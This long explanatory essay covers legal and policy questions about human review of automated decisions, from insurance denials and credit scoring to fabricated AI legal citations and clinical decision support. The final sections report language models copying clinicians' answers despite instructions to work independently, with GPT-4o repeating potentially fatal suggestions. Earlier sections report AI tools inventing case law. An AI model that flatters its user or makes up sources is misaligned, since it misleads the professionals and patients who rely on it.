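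Justice Ginsburg noted that a consultant whom insurers hire repeatedly may lean towards finding people fit for work, and that a treating doctor may favour the patient in a close case. Because the plan's neurologist had examined Nord, the decision did not settle what happens when the plan's doctor only reads the file.

In *Calvert v. Firstar Finance* (2005), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an insurer's reliance on a file review. Liberty Life had decided against Kelly Calvert after a doctor reviewed her file without seeing her. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with a file review by a qualified doctor. But they said that failing to examine the claimant can raise doubts about whether a decision was thorough and accurate, especially when the plan gave the insurer the right to examine her.

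Liberty had that right but did not use it. Its reviewer wrote that no objective data supported Calvert's limitations, although the file contained X-rays and CT scans. He also in effect disbelieved what she said about her symptoms without having met her. The court held the decision arbitrary. The lack of an examination was only one reason, and it might not have mattered if the review had been careful.

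A policy clause reserving the right to examine a claimant is useful evidence, because it shows that the insurer expected to need examinations sometimes and could have had one. But if the clause were the only ground for criticism, an insurer could escape criticism by leaving it out of its next policy. The better reason for examining Calvert is that the decision depended on whether to believe her about her pain. A reviewer can judge a scan from the file, but is poorly placed to judge whether somebody is exaggerating.

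Disability claims can also involve much more money than the PxDx cases. Suppose a disability benefit is worth $2,000 a month for ten years, or $240,000, and an examination costs $1,500. The examination is worth its cost if it corrects a wrong decision in more than one case in 160. A claim for a $350 blood test is too small to justify sending someone to a specialist. Reading the file costs much less than an examination, and an insurer that considers even that too expensive can pay the claim without reading it.

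### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns a program called nH Predict. Unlike PxDx, which looks up codes, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, who are members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the families of deceased members, allege that the company ended payment on the dates the program predicted and overrode the patients' doctors.

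The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. Very few patients appeal, according to the complaint, so the figure cannot show how often the program was wrong about everyone else. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the patients pursue two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not find that the program had replaced them, and he made no finding about its accuracy. In early 2026 the sides were still arguing over which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over.

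Contract promises were central to the surviving legal claims against both insurers. These promises offer members weak protection because an insurer can change them. If an insurer stated in its plan documents that software would deny some requests for coverage, members would have little to enforce unless a statute required a clinician to decide.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California strengthened its statute with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the process, but it must use the individual patient's information, not only data about groups.

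Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" would matter little under the act, which covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools. In its reply, Cigna describes PxDx as software that matches codes. The act's requirement to consider the patient's history would also be very hard to meet without opening the file. The refusals in *Kisting-Leung* came before the act, so that case will not test it.

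Other states have followed. Texas has barred insurers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make even part of a decision that care is not medically necessary. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, more closely addresses the PxDx dispute. It requires a medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule seems better targeted, because signing a refusal unread does equally little for the patient whether it came from a program or a junior employee.

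Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to have a physician or other professional with relevant expertise review any denial based on medical necessity before issuing it. A similar rule applies in the WISeR model, a federal trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the trial use software to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, but only a licensed clinician may decide to deny a request. The companies earn a share of the money their denials save, which gives them a reason to keep the clinicians' reviews short.

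State laws also leave out many patients. A large employer often pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to run the plan. ERISA exempts these self-funded plans, which cover most American workers with employer insurance, from state insurance law. If a member appeals a refusal based on a medical judgment, federal law requires the plan to consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision. Because so few patients appeal, most first refusals never get this second review.

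None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, and a fixed minimum would be crude, because a doctor may need ten seconds to see that a claim is a duplicate and half an hour to understand a complicated illness. Much the same difficulty arises under European data-protection law in deciding whether a person or a program really made a decision. An insurance regulator could learn a good deal from records companies already keep, such as how many refusals each director signed in a month, whether the director opened the file, and how often the director overruled the software. A director who signs 60,000 refusals without ever overruling the software should have to explain how that happened.

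## Human sign-off on credit scores and court filings

The problem of the unread insurance claim also arises in European data-protection law. In a German credit case, one company produced a customer's score and a separate lender refused the loan. The customer struggled to learn why, because the scoring company would not fully explain the score and the lender was probably unable to.

### Who refused the loan

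SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely a consumer is to pay. It assumes that people will behave like others who share their characteristics. After it supplied negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, a lender turned her down. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

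The data-protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

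In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
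3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA had argued that any harm came from the lender's independent decision, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. The judges thought accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the lender, but lenders generally do not have one.

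The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, so the ruling did not abolish credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the exception, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### The loan officer's signature

The CJEU considered how far the outcome depended on the score, not whether anyone at the lender had read OQ's application. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the score therefore still falls under Article 22 even when a loan officer signs the decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner saw the judgment's wider relevance the day it was issued, comparing credit agencies with the AI systems that organisations use to prepare decisions.

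A high refusal rate can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a score is good enough that a careful officer who read every file would still refuse 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants. An officer who read nothing would refuse all 100. The rates are close, but three people would get a loan only from the careful officer. To tell the two officers apart, a regulator would have to look at what they did with the files. The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers behave, which it does not control.

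A lender that wants its officers to make real decisions has to give them evidence to weigh against the score, such as payslips, bank statements or the applicant's explanation of an old debt, and permission to lend when the score is low. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong, and an officer who saw only the score could not have known whether she was right.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

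The CJEU ruled after Britain had left the EU, so its judgment does not bind British courts. Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with its own test in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the relevant section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under that test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

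The Act is more permissive than the GDPR. It restricts automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may automate most other significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows ministers to do so by regulation.

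Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services than for other organisations, which need somebody to actually consider the case. The services' decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An official who could have intervened but never did would be enough to avoid the rule.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, published draft criteria in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it expects the following of the person involved:

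- **Authority:** the discretion and power to change the decision.
- **Information:** consideration of the data and factors behind the decision.
- **Competence:** enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- **Timing:** a review before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

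The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, a human made the decision and the machine only applied it. A company could try to apply this reasoning much more broadly, and Cigna would presumably apply it to the code lists behind its batch denials. The exception is not meant for systems that evaluate individuals, such as credit scoring.

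### Reviewers under pressure

The ICO's draft sets no minimum review time, but its findings on recruitment show why time matters. Employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

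The ICO gives the example of a manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score and can read the candidates' answers, but looks at the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although these candidates most needed somebody to read their answers. A manager can therefore make real decisions about some candidates and give only nominal sign-off to others while using the same software.

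The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticised ICO guidance for leaving a "massive loophole". EPIC feared that an organisation could escape the rules by having a person press a button while the program made all the meaningful decisions. Under the 2026 draft, that person's involvement would not count as meaningful, so the rules would still apply. But organisations still judge their own involvement first, and most employers in the recruitment study judged it too generously. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently.

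An automated decision is still automated if a person reviews it later on appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a retrospective review requested by the person affected. A lender can offer intervention instead of involvement, but it must then treat its decisions as automated and provide the other safeguards. As with insurance appeals, the review helps only the people who ask for it.

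The criteria could still change. The guidance remained a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. But the basic idea is unlikely to disappear. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) noted that the ICO was already warning organisations in 2019 not to let reviewers "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

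### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR asks whether a person took the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with an earlier problem, which is whether the system's design allows anyone to oversee it. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

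- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness or screens job applicants is generally on the high-risk list. Legal research tools that private lawyers use are not on the list, although some tools for judges are.

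These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on that list, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, lenders in the EU must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 should eventually help a loan officer who cannot make sense of a score, but it does not clearly entitle the officer to see the secret weights.

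### Ayinde and the cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre took his case and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister. The written grounds she signed cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says that it "may".

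The High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes what followed. On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. The law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies but never received any. In March the law centre sent the council a reply drafted by Forey, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, had approved the draft after asking only to change "me" and "I" to "we". A judge, Ritchie, ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

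The High Court heard a second case at the same time. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He did legal research with publicly available AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to Dias, the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or support the argument.

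Hussain admitted what he had done. Forey denied using AI to research or draft the grounds, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court said that either she had cited fake cases deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that each would be contempt of court. But the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault. They warned that this was not a precedent. They referred Forey, Amadigwe, Hussain and Hussain's firm to the regulators, and cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had passed on every letter and followed instructions.

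### The duty to check

Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the court's judgment, said that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. She listed the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Sharp compared this to relying on the work of a trainee, which lawyers already had a duty to check.

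The check has to come from outside the program. In the American case *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited, and he asked ChatGPT to summarise them. An English tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the risk by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure, but the High Court did not think this would reduce it materially.

After confirming that a cited case exists, a lawyer also has to open the judgment and find the passage that supports the argument. In the same tribunal case, a taxpayer used AI to help write his arguments, and it gave him real cases that did not support them.

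If a lawyer fails to check, the court can respond with public criticism, a costs order, referral to a regulator, or proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges said that criticism alone would rarely be enough. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can also be a crime.

Professional bodies had been publishing warnings since 2023, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not working. It called for "practical and effective measures" from managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to ensure that every lawyer understands and follows the rules. At future hearings of this kind, the court can be expected to ask whether those leaders have done so. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her training, although her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate. The judges asked her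 regulator to look into the supervision.

Haringey Law Centre now requires its staff to check every citation a barrister gives them. A firm could also require a full copy of each judgment with the draft, which would have exposed all five of Forey's cases before filing.

### Why the credit officer has a better excuse

Applying the ICO's criteria to both jobs, with time to review in place of timing, shows how different they are:

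| | Lawyer signing a filing | Officer approving a credit decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Can remove any citation | Can depart from the score only if the lender allows it |
| Information | Can read the judgment, often free online | Usually cannot see how the score arose |
| Time | Needs minutes to find a case and longer to read it | Could spend all day on the score without learning its weights |
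| Competence | Reads judgments as an ordinary part of the job | Needs training in what the score leaves out |

Searching for five cases takes perhaps ten minutes (C in the earlier formula) and catches almost every invented one (s is close to 1). The harm (L) includes wasted work for the other side, wasted court time and possibly the loss of the client's case. Even a small chance of a fake citation justifies the search, so a lawyer who skips it has very little defence.

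A loan officer who studies a credit score more closely will catch almost no errors, because the officer cannot see what went into it. It makes sense for the law to put more of the responsibility on SCHUFA, which can see the inputs. The Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction for clinical software by asking whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The score's secrecy excuses the officer only for failing to explain it, since the officer can still examine the applicant's own documents. A lender that gives its officers no time or power to do so should treat its refusals as automated.

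Amadigwe's position was closer to the loan officer's than Forey's was. He was relying on a barrister, and it had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. The High Court asked his regulator to consider how he had satisfied himself that she was competent and how he had responded to the council's letters. His trust in her was much easier to defend before those letters arrived than afterwards, when he could have searched for the five cases himself. A loan officer can get a similar warning. If an applicant says a debt on her record belongs to somebody else, the officer can look into it without knowing how much it lowered her score.

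## Clinicians who follow decision-support software

Decision-support software gives clinicians recommendations about particular patients. Clinicians are usually better able to check this advice than a loan officer who sees only a credit score, because they can examine the patient or the scan themselves and compare what they find with the program's answer. American law exempts some programs from regulation on the assumption that clinicians can check the advice. In experiments, the software usually improves clinicians' decisions, but clinicians also accept a good deal of wrong advice.

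### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four statutory conditions, all of which a program must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
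2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

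A program that analyzes mammograms is a device because it fails the first condition, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its results. Software that provides recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The main change concerns programs that give one recommendation instead of a list. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that a single answer may encourage automation bias, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, and the FDA treated such programs as failing the third condition. They still fail it in principle, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends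 a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) points out. In practice, the developer will have to decide first whether only one option is appropriate, and the developer has an obvious interest in the answer.

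The FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third condition, according to the National Law Review. The change has a limited effect because urgency still counts under the fourth condition, since a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore avoid the device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot.

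Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach has not changed. That seems right, since the independent-review condition is in the statute, so the FDA could not have removed it.

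The condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it may well be negligent but does not turn the software into a device.

### Reviewing a model that nobody can inspect

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, calculates its answers using billions of numbers. No clinician can trace these calculations, so it might seem that clinicians can't review the basis for the model's advice.

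The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's general method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA also thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It expects this background information however complex or secret the software is, although developers may meet the condition in other ways.

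For some recommendations, checking the cited source and the patient's details is enough. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic for a chest infection and cites a guideline. The doctor can open the guideline, see whether it covers this kind of infection, and check the patient's allergies and kidney function. If everything fits, the doctor has good grounds for prescribing the drug, even without knowing how the program arrived at it.

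Estimates are harder to review. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. The doctor can confirm that the inputs are correct and that the program did well in similar patients, but has no way to work out whether an estimate of 30% is right for this patient. Relying on a well-tested program may still be sensible, since doctors accept many things, including laboratory tests, because of their general record. But it is hard to call this independent review, because the doctor's confidence comes almost entirely from the program.

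Language models also give reasons for their answers, which are useful because a clinician can check them, but they don't reliably show how the model reached its answer. In a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the program's output described a patient as having a fever. One clinician looked at the case again and objected, because the temperature was 99.6°F and a fever starts at 100.4°F. The program's immediate response agreed with the clinician. An important finding left out of the output would have been much harder to notice.

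A clinician can therefore meet the condition with an opaque model if they can check the facts and sources the recommendation rests on and have time to do so. Otherwise, it makes more sense to regulate the program as a device, because someone else then has to test what the clinician cannot check.

### Who is liable when the advice is unusual

Whether the program is a device does not settle whether the clinician was careful. Most discussion of that question starts from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), who in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* worked through what could happen when a physician receives advice from an AI system. They considered whether the advice matched usual care, whether it was correct and whether the physician followed it. This is how it works out when the advice departs from usual care:

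| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects it and gives usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice was right** | The patient does well and has no claim. | The patient suffers avoidable harm, but the clinician has a strong defence. |
| **Advice was wrong** | The patient suffers harm from unusual care. The clinician is most exposed here. | The patient does well and has no claim. |

A clinician who followed a program's wrong advice has to justify an unusual treatment, and "the program recommended it" is a weak justification by itself. Under England's Bolam test, a program does not count as a responsible body of doctors, although some doctors might testify that they would have trusted it.

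If the software recommends usual care, the legal risk falls on the clinician who rejects the advice when it was right. A clinician who follows it has a good defence even if it was wrong, because colleagues would have done the same without the program.

Price, Gerke and Cohen thought this gave physicians an unfortunate incentive to use the program only to confirm what they would have done anyway, since that is the safest course. But a program is most valuable when it correctly recommends something most doctors would not have tried.

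Courts could come to hold doctors liable for ignoring a cheap and well-tested program, much as *The T. J. Hooper* held a tug owner liable for not having working radios. Aiersilan (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* that physicians may face liability both for relying on wrong advice and for failing to use an accurate tool. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper cites no decided case. No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting the advice of a modern AI system.

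The table also sorts cases by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the clinician could not have known. As in *Barnett*, breach does not depend on hindsight. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner and the doctor refuses because the patient mentioned a recent fall that is not in the record. If the patient then has a stroke, the advice was right in hindsight, but the doctor had a good reason to reject it.

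### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Because there are no appellate decisions, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judge hypothetical cases. American juries decide many malpractice claims, so their likely reactions affect which cases settle and for how much.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a standard or unusual drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the recommended dose was standard, participants judged physicians who accepted it more favorably than those who rejected it, as the legal analysis would predict. But when the recommended dose was unusual, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not protect the physician in the same way. Participants seemed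 to give physicians some credit for following the AI, which makes accepting an unusual dose less risky for the physician than the legal analysis suggests, and rejecting it more risky.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, studied a different mistake. Their participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682) and was being sued. The versions differed only in what participants learned about an AI system. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

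| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct alert fared much worse than one who had no AI. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, although the improvement in the cancer cases was small enough to be due to chance.

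Participants treated the false-alarm figure as an excuse, though it is a good reason for a second look. If half of the alerts are false, a patient whose scan sets off an alert has about a 50% chance of a brain bleed before the radiologist looks. In terms of p × s × L > C, p is very high and C is the few minutes it takes to look again. The participants had only a short written account, but a lawyer for the patient could explain this to a real jury.

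The participants also decided alone, with no expert witnesses and no instructions from a judge. The experiments are better evidence of which way AI shifts jurors' verdicts than of how many radiologists would lose in court. If radiologists expect jurors to react like this, some will order a follow-up scan after every alert to protect themselves, and patients will have tests that their radiologists thought unnecessary.

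### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
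| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists could see the images, so the opportunity to examine a case directly was not enough to prevent these errors. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The rate of harm in practice would depend on how often the program was wrong. A 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital should accept, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program.

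In a more recent lung pathology trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the program's prediction was incorrect in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2.3%). In 32 observations (0.6%), the pathologist was less accurate after seeing the prediction, and 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting an incorrect prediction.

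The overall rate of 0.6% is reassuring, and it is the figure a hospital needs to judge whether its patients are safe. But if those 12 all fall within the 120 wrong predictions, as the definition implies, the pathologist adopted a harmful error about one time in ten when there was one to adopt. This second rate is the better measure of whether a hospital's pathologists are a dependable check on the program.

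Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Many such alerts are trivial, and people who see dozens a day learn to dismiss them. Doctors in the same hospital may therefore accept a confident diagnosis from software too readily and also dismiss a warning about a dangerous drug combination.

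### Trials with language models

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients with help from a language model. The researchers had instructed the model, a version of GPT-4, to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. They randomly assigned the physicians to see the model's answer either before or after giving their own.

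Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians at 75% without the program, 85% when they saw its answer first and 82% when they saw it second. The gain was largest in the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. In the group that saw the program second, seeing its answer raised scores on these decisions in 52 cases, lowered them in 12 (about 8%) and left them unchanged in 83.

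The 75% baseline came from the second group's own first answers, not from a separate group working without AI, so some of that group's improvement could come from answering a second time. A second try probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the group that saw the program first improved at least as much.

An earlier trial with ordinary GPT-4 used the same cases and found no significant improvement. The researchers credit their special instructions for the difference. They may be right, but the physicians also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

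Other results are mostly favourable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of 92 physicians making decisions about treatment and testing. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer on each case. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with reference material, and 66.3 with an AI program that drew on the same material.

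The scores in the lung cancer study measured how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan covered, not whether patients would have done better. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that made the program. The middle figure shows that reference material alone accounted for more than half of the gain, so a hospital worried about automation bias could get much of the benefit by giving doctors the relevant evidence without a recommendation.

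In these trials the program was usually right, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, either unaltered or with deliberate errors in three of the six. Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored about 85%, and those given the set with errors scored about 73%. The physicians could ignore the recommendations and look things up elsewhere, but many evidently did not.

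### Whether the usual remedies work

All the physicians in the Qazi trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training did not prevent the damage. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians reviewed written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and a deliberately biased program lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the program also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not a significant improvement. The highlighting should have exposed the bias, since it sometimes pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites evidence that explanations written by language models can influence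 whether clinicians accept the advice.

Citations ought to work better, because a clinician can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a program's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the program's answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

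In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the program gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the program, but abandoned it in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Checking sources therefore worked well when it revealed that the support was missing, but it made a wrong answer more convincing when a source seemed to fit. The numbers are small and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers came with convincing sources, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a problem for the FDA's independent-review condition. These physicians had the sources on the screen and were specifically told to assess them, which is more than a busy doctor usually has, yet a third of the time they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

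Physicians in the Everett trial did not do better when they committed to their own opinion before seeing the program's. Overall scores were similar whichever came first, and physicians who saw the program first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Many people recommend judging first because they expect it to help clinicians notice a disagreement instead of drifting towards whatever they read first.

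This result does not show that judging first is useless. If a program is right more often than the physician, a physician who defers to it will score well in any trial where the program makes few mistakes. Suppose the program is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician alone in 75. A physician who always defers to the program will be right in 90 cases but catch none of its 10 errors. To find out whether judging first protects patients, researchers would have to randomise the order and include enough wrong advice to compare how often each group catches it. The Chanda study included enough wrong advice, but all its physicians judged first, so it shows only that many errors went uncaught under that order.

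Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the program, which tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the program's list 3% of the time when the program answered first, and 48% of the time when it had been given the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A physician who judges first may therefore think the program has confirmed a diagnosis that it has mostly copied.

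In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about 61 published cases, giving 21 versions of eight models a clinician's opinion that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

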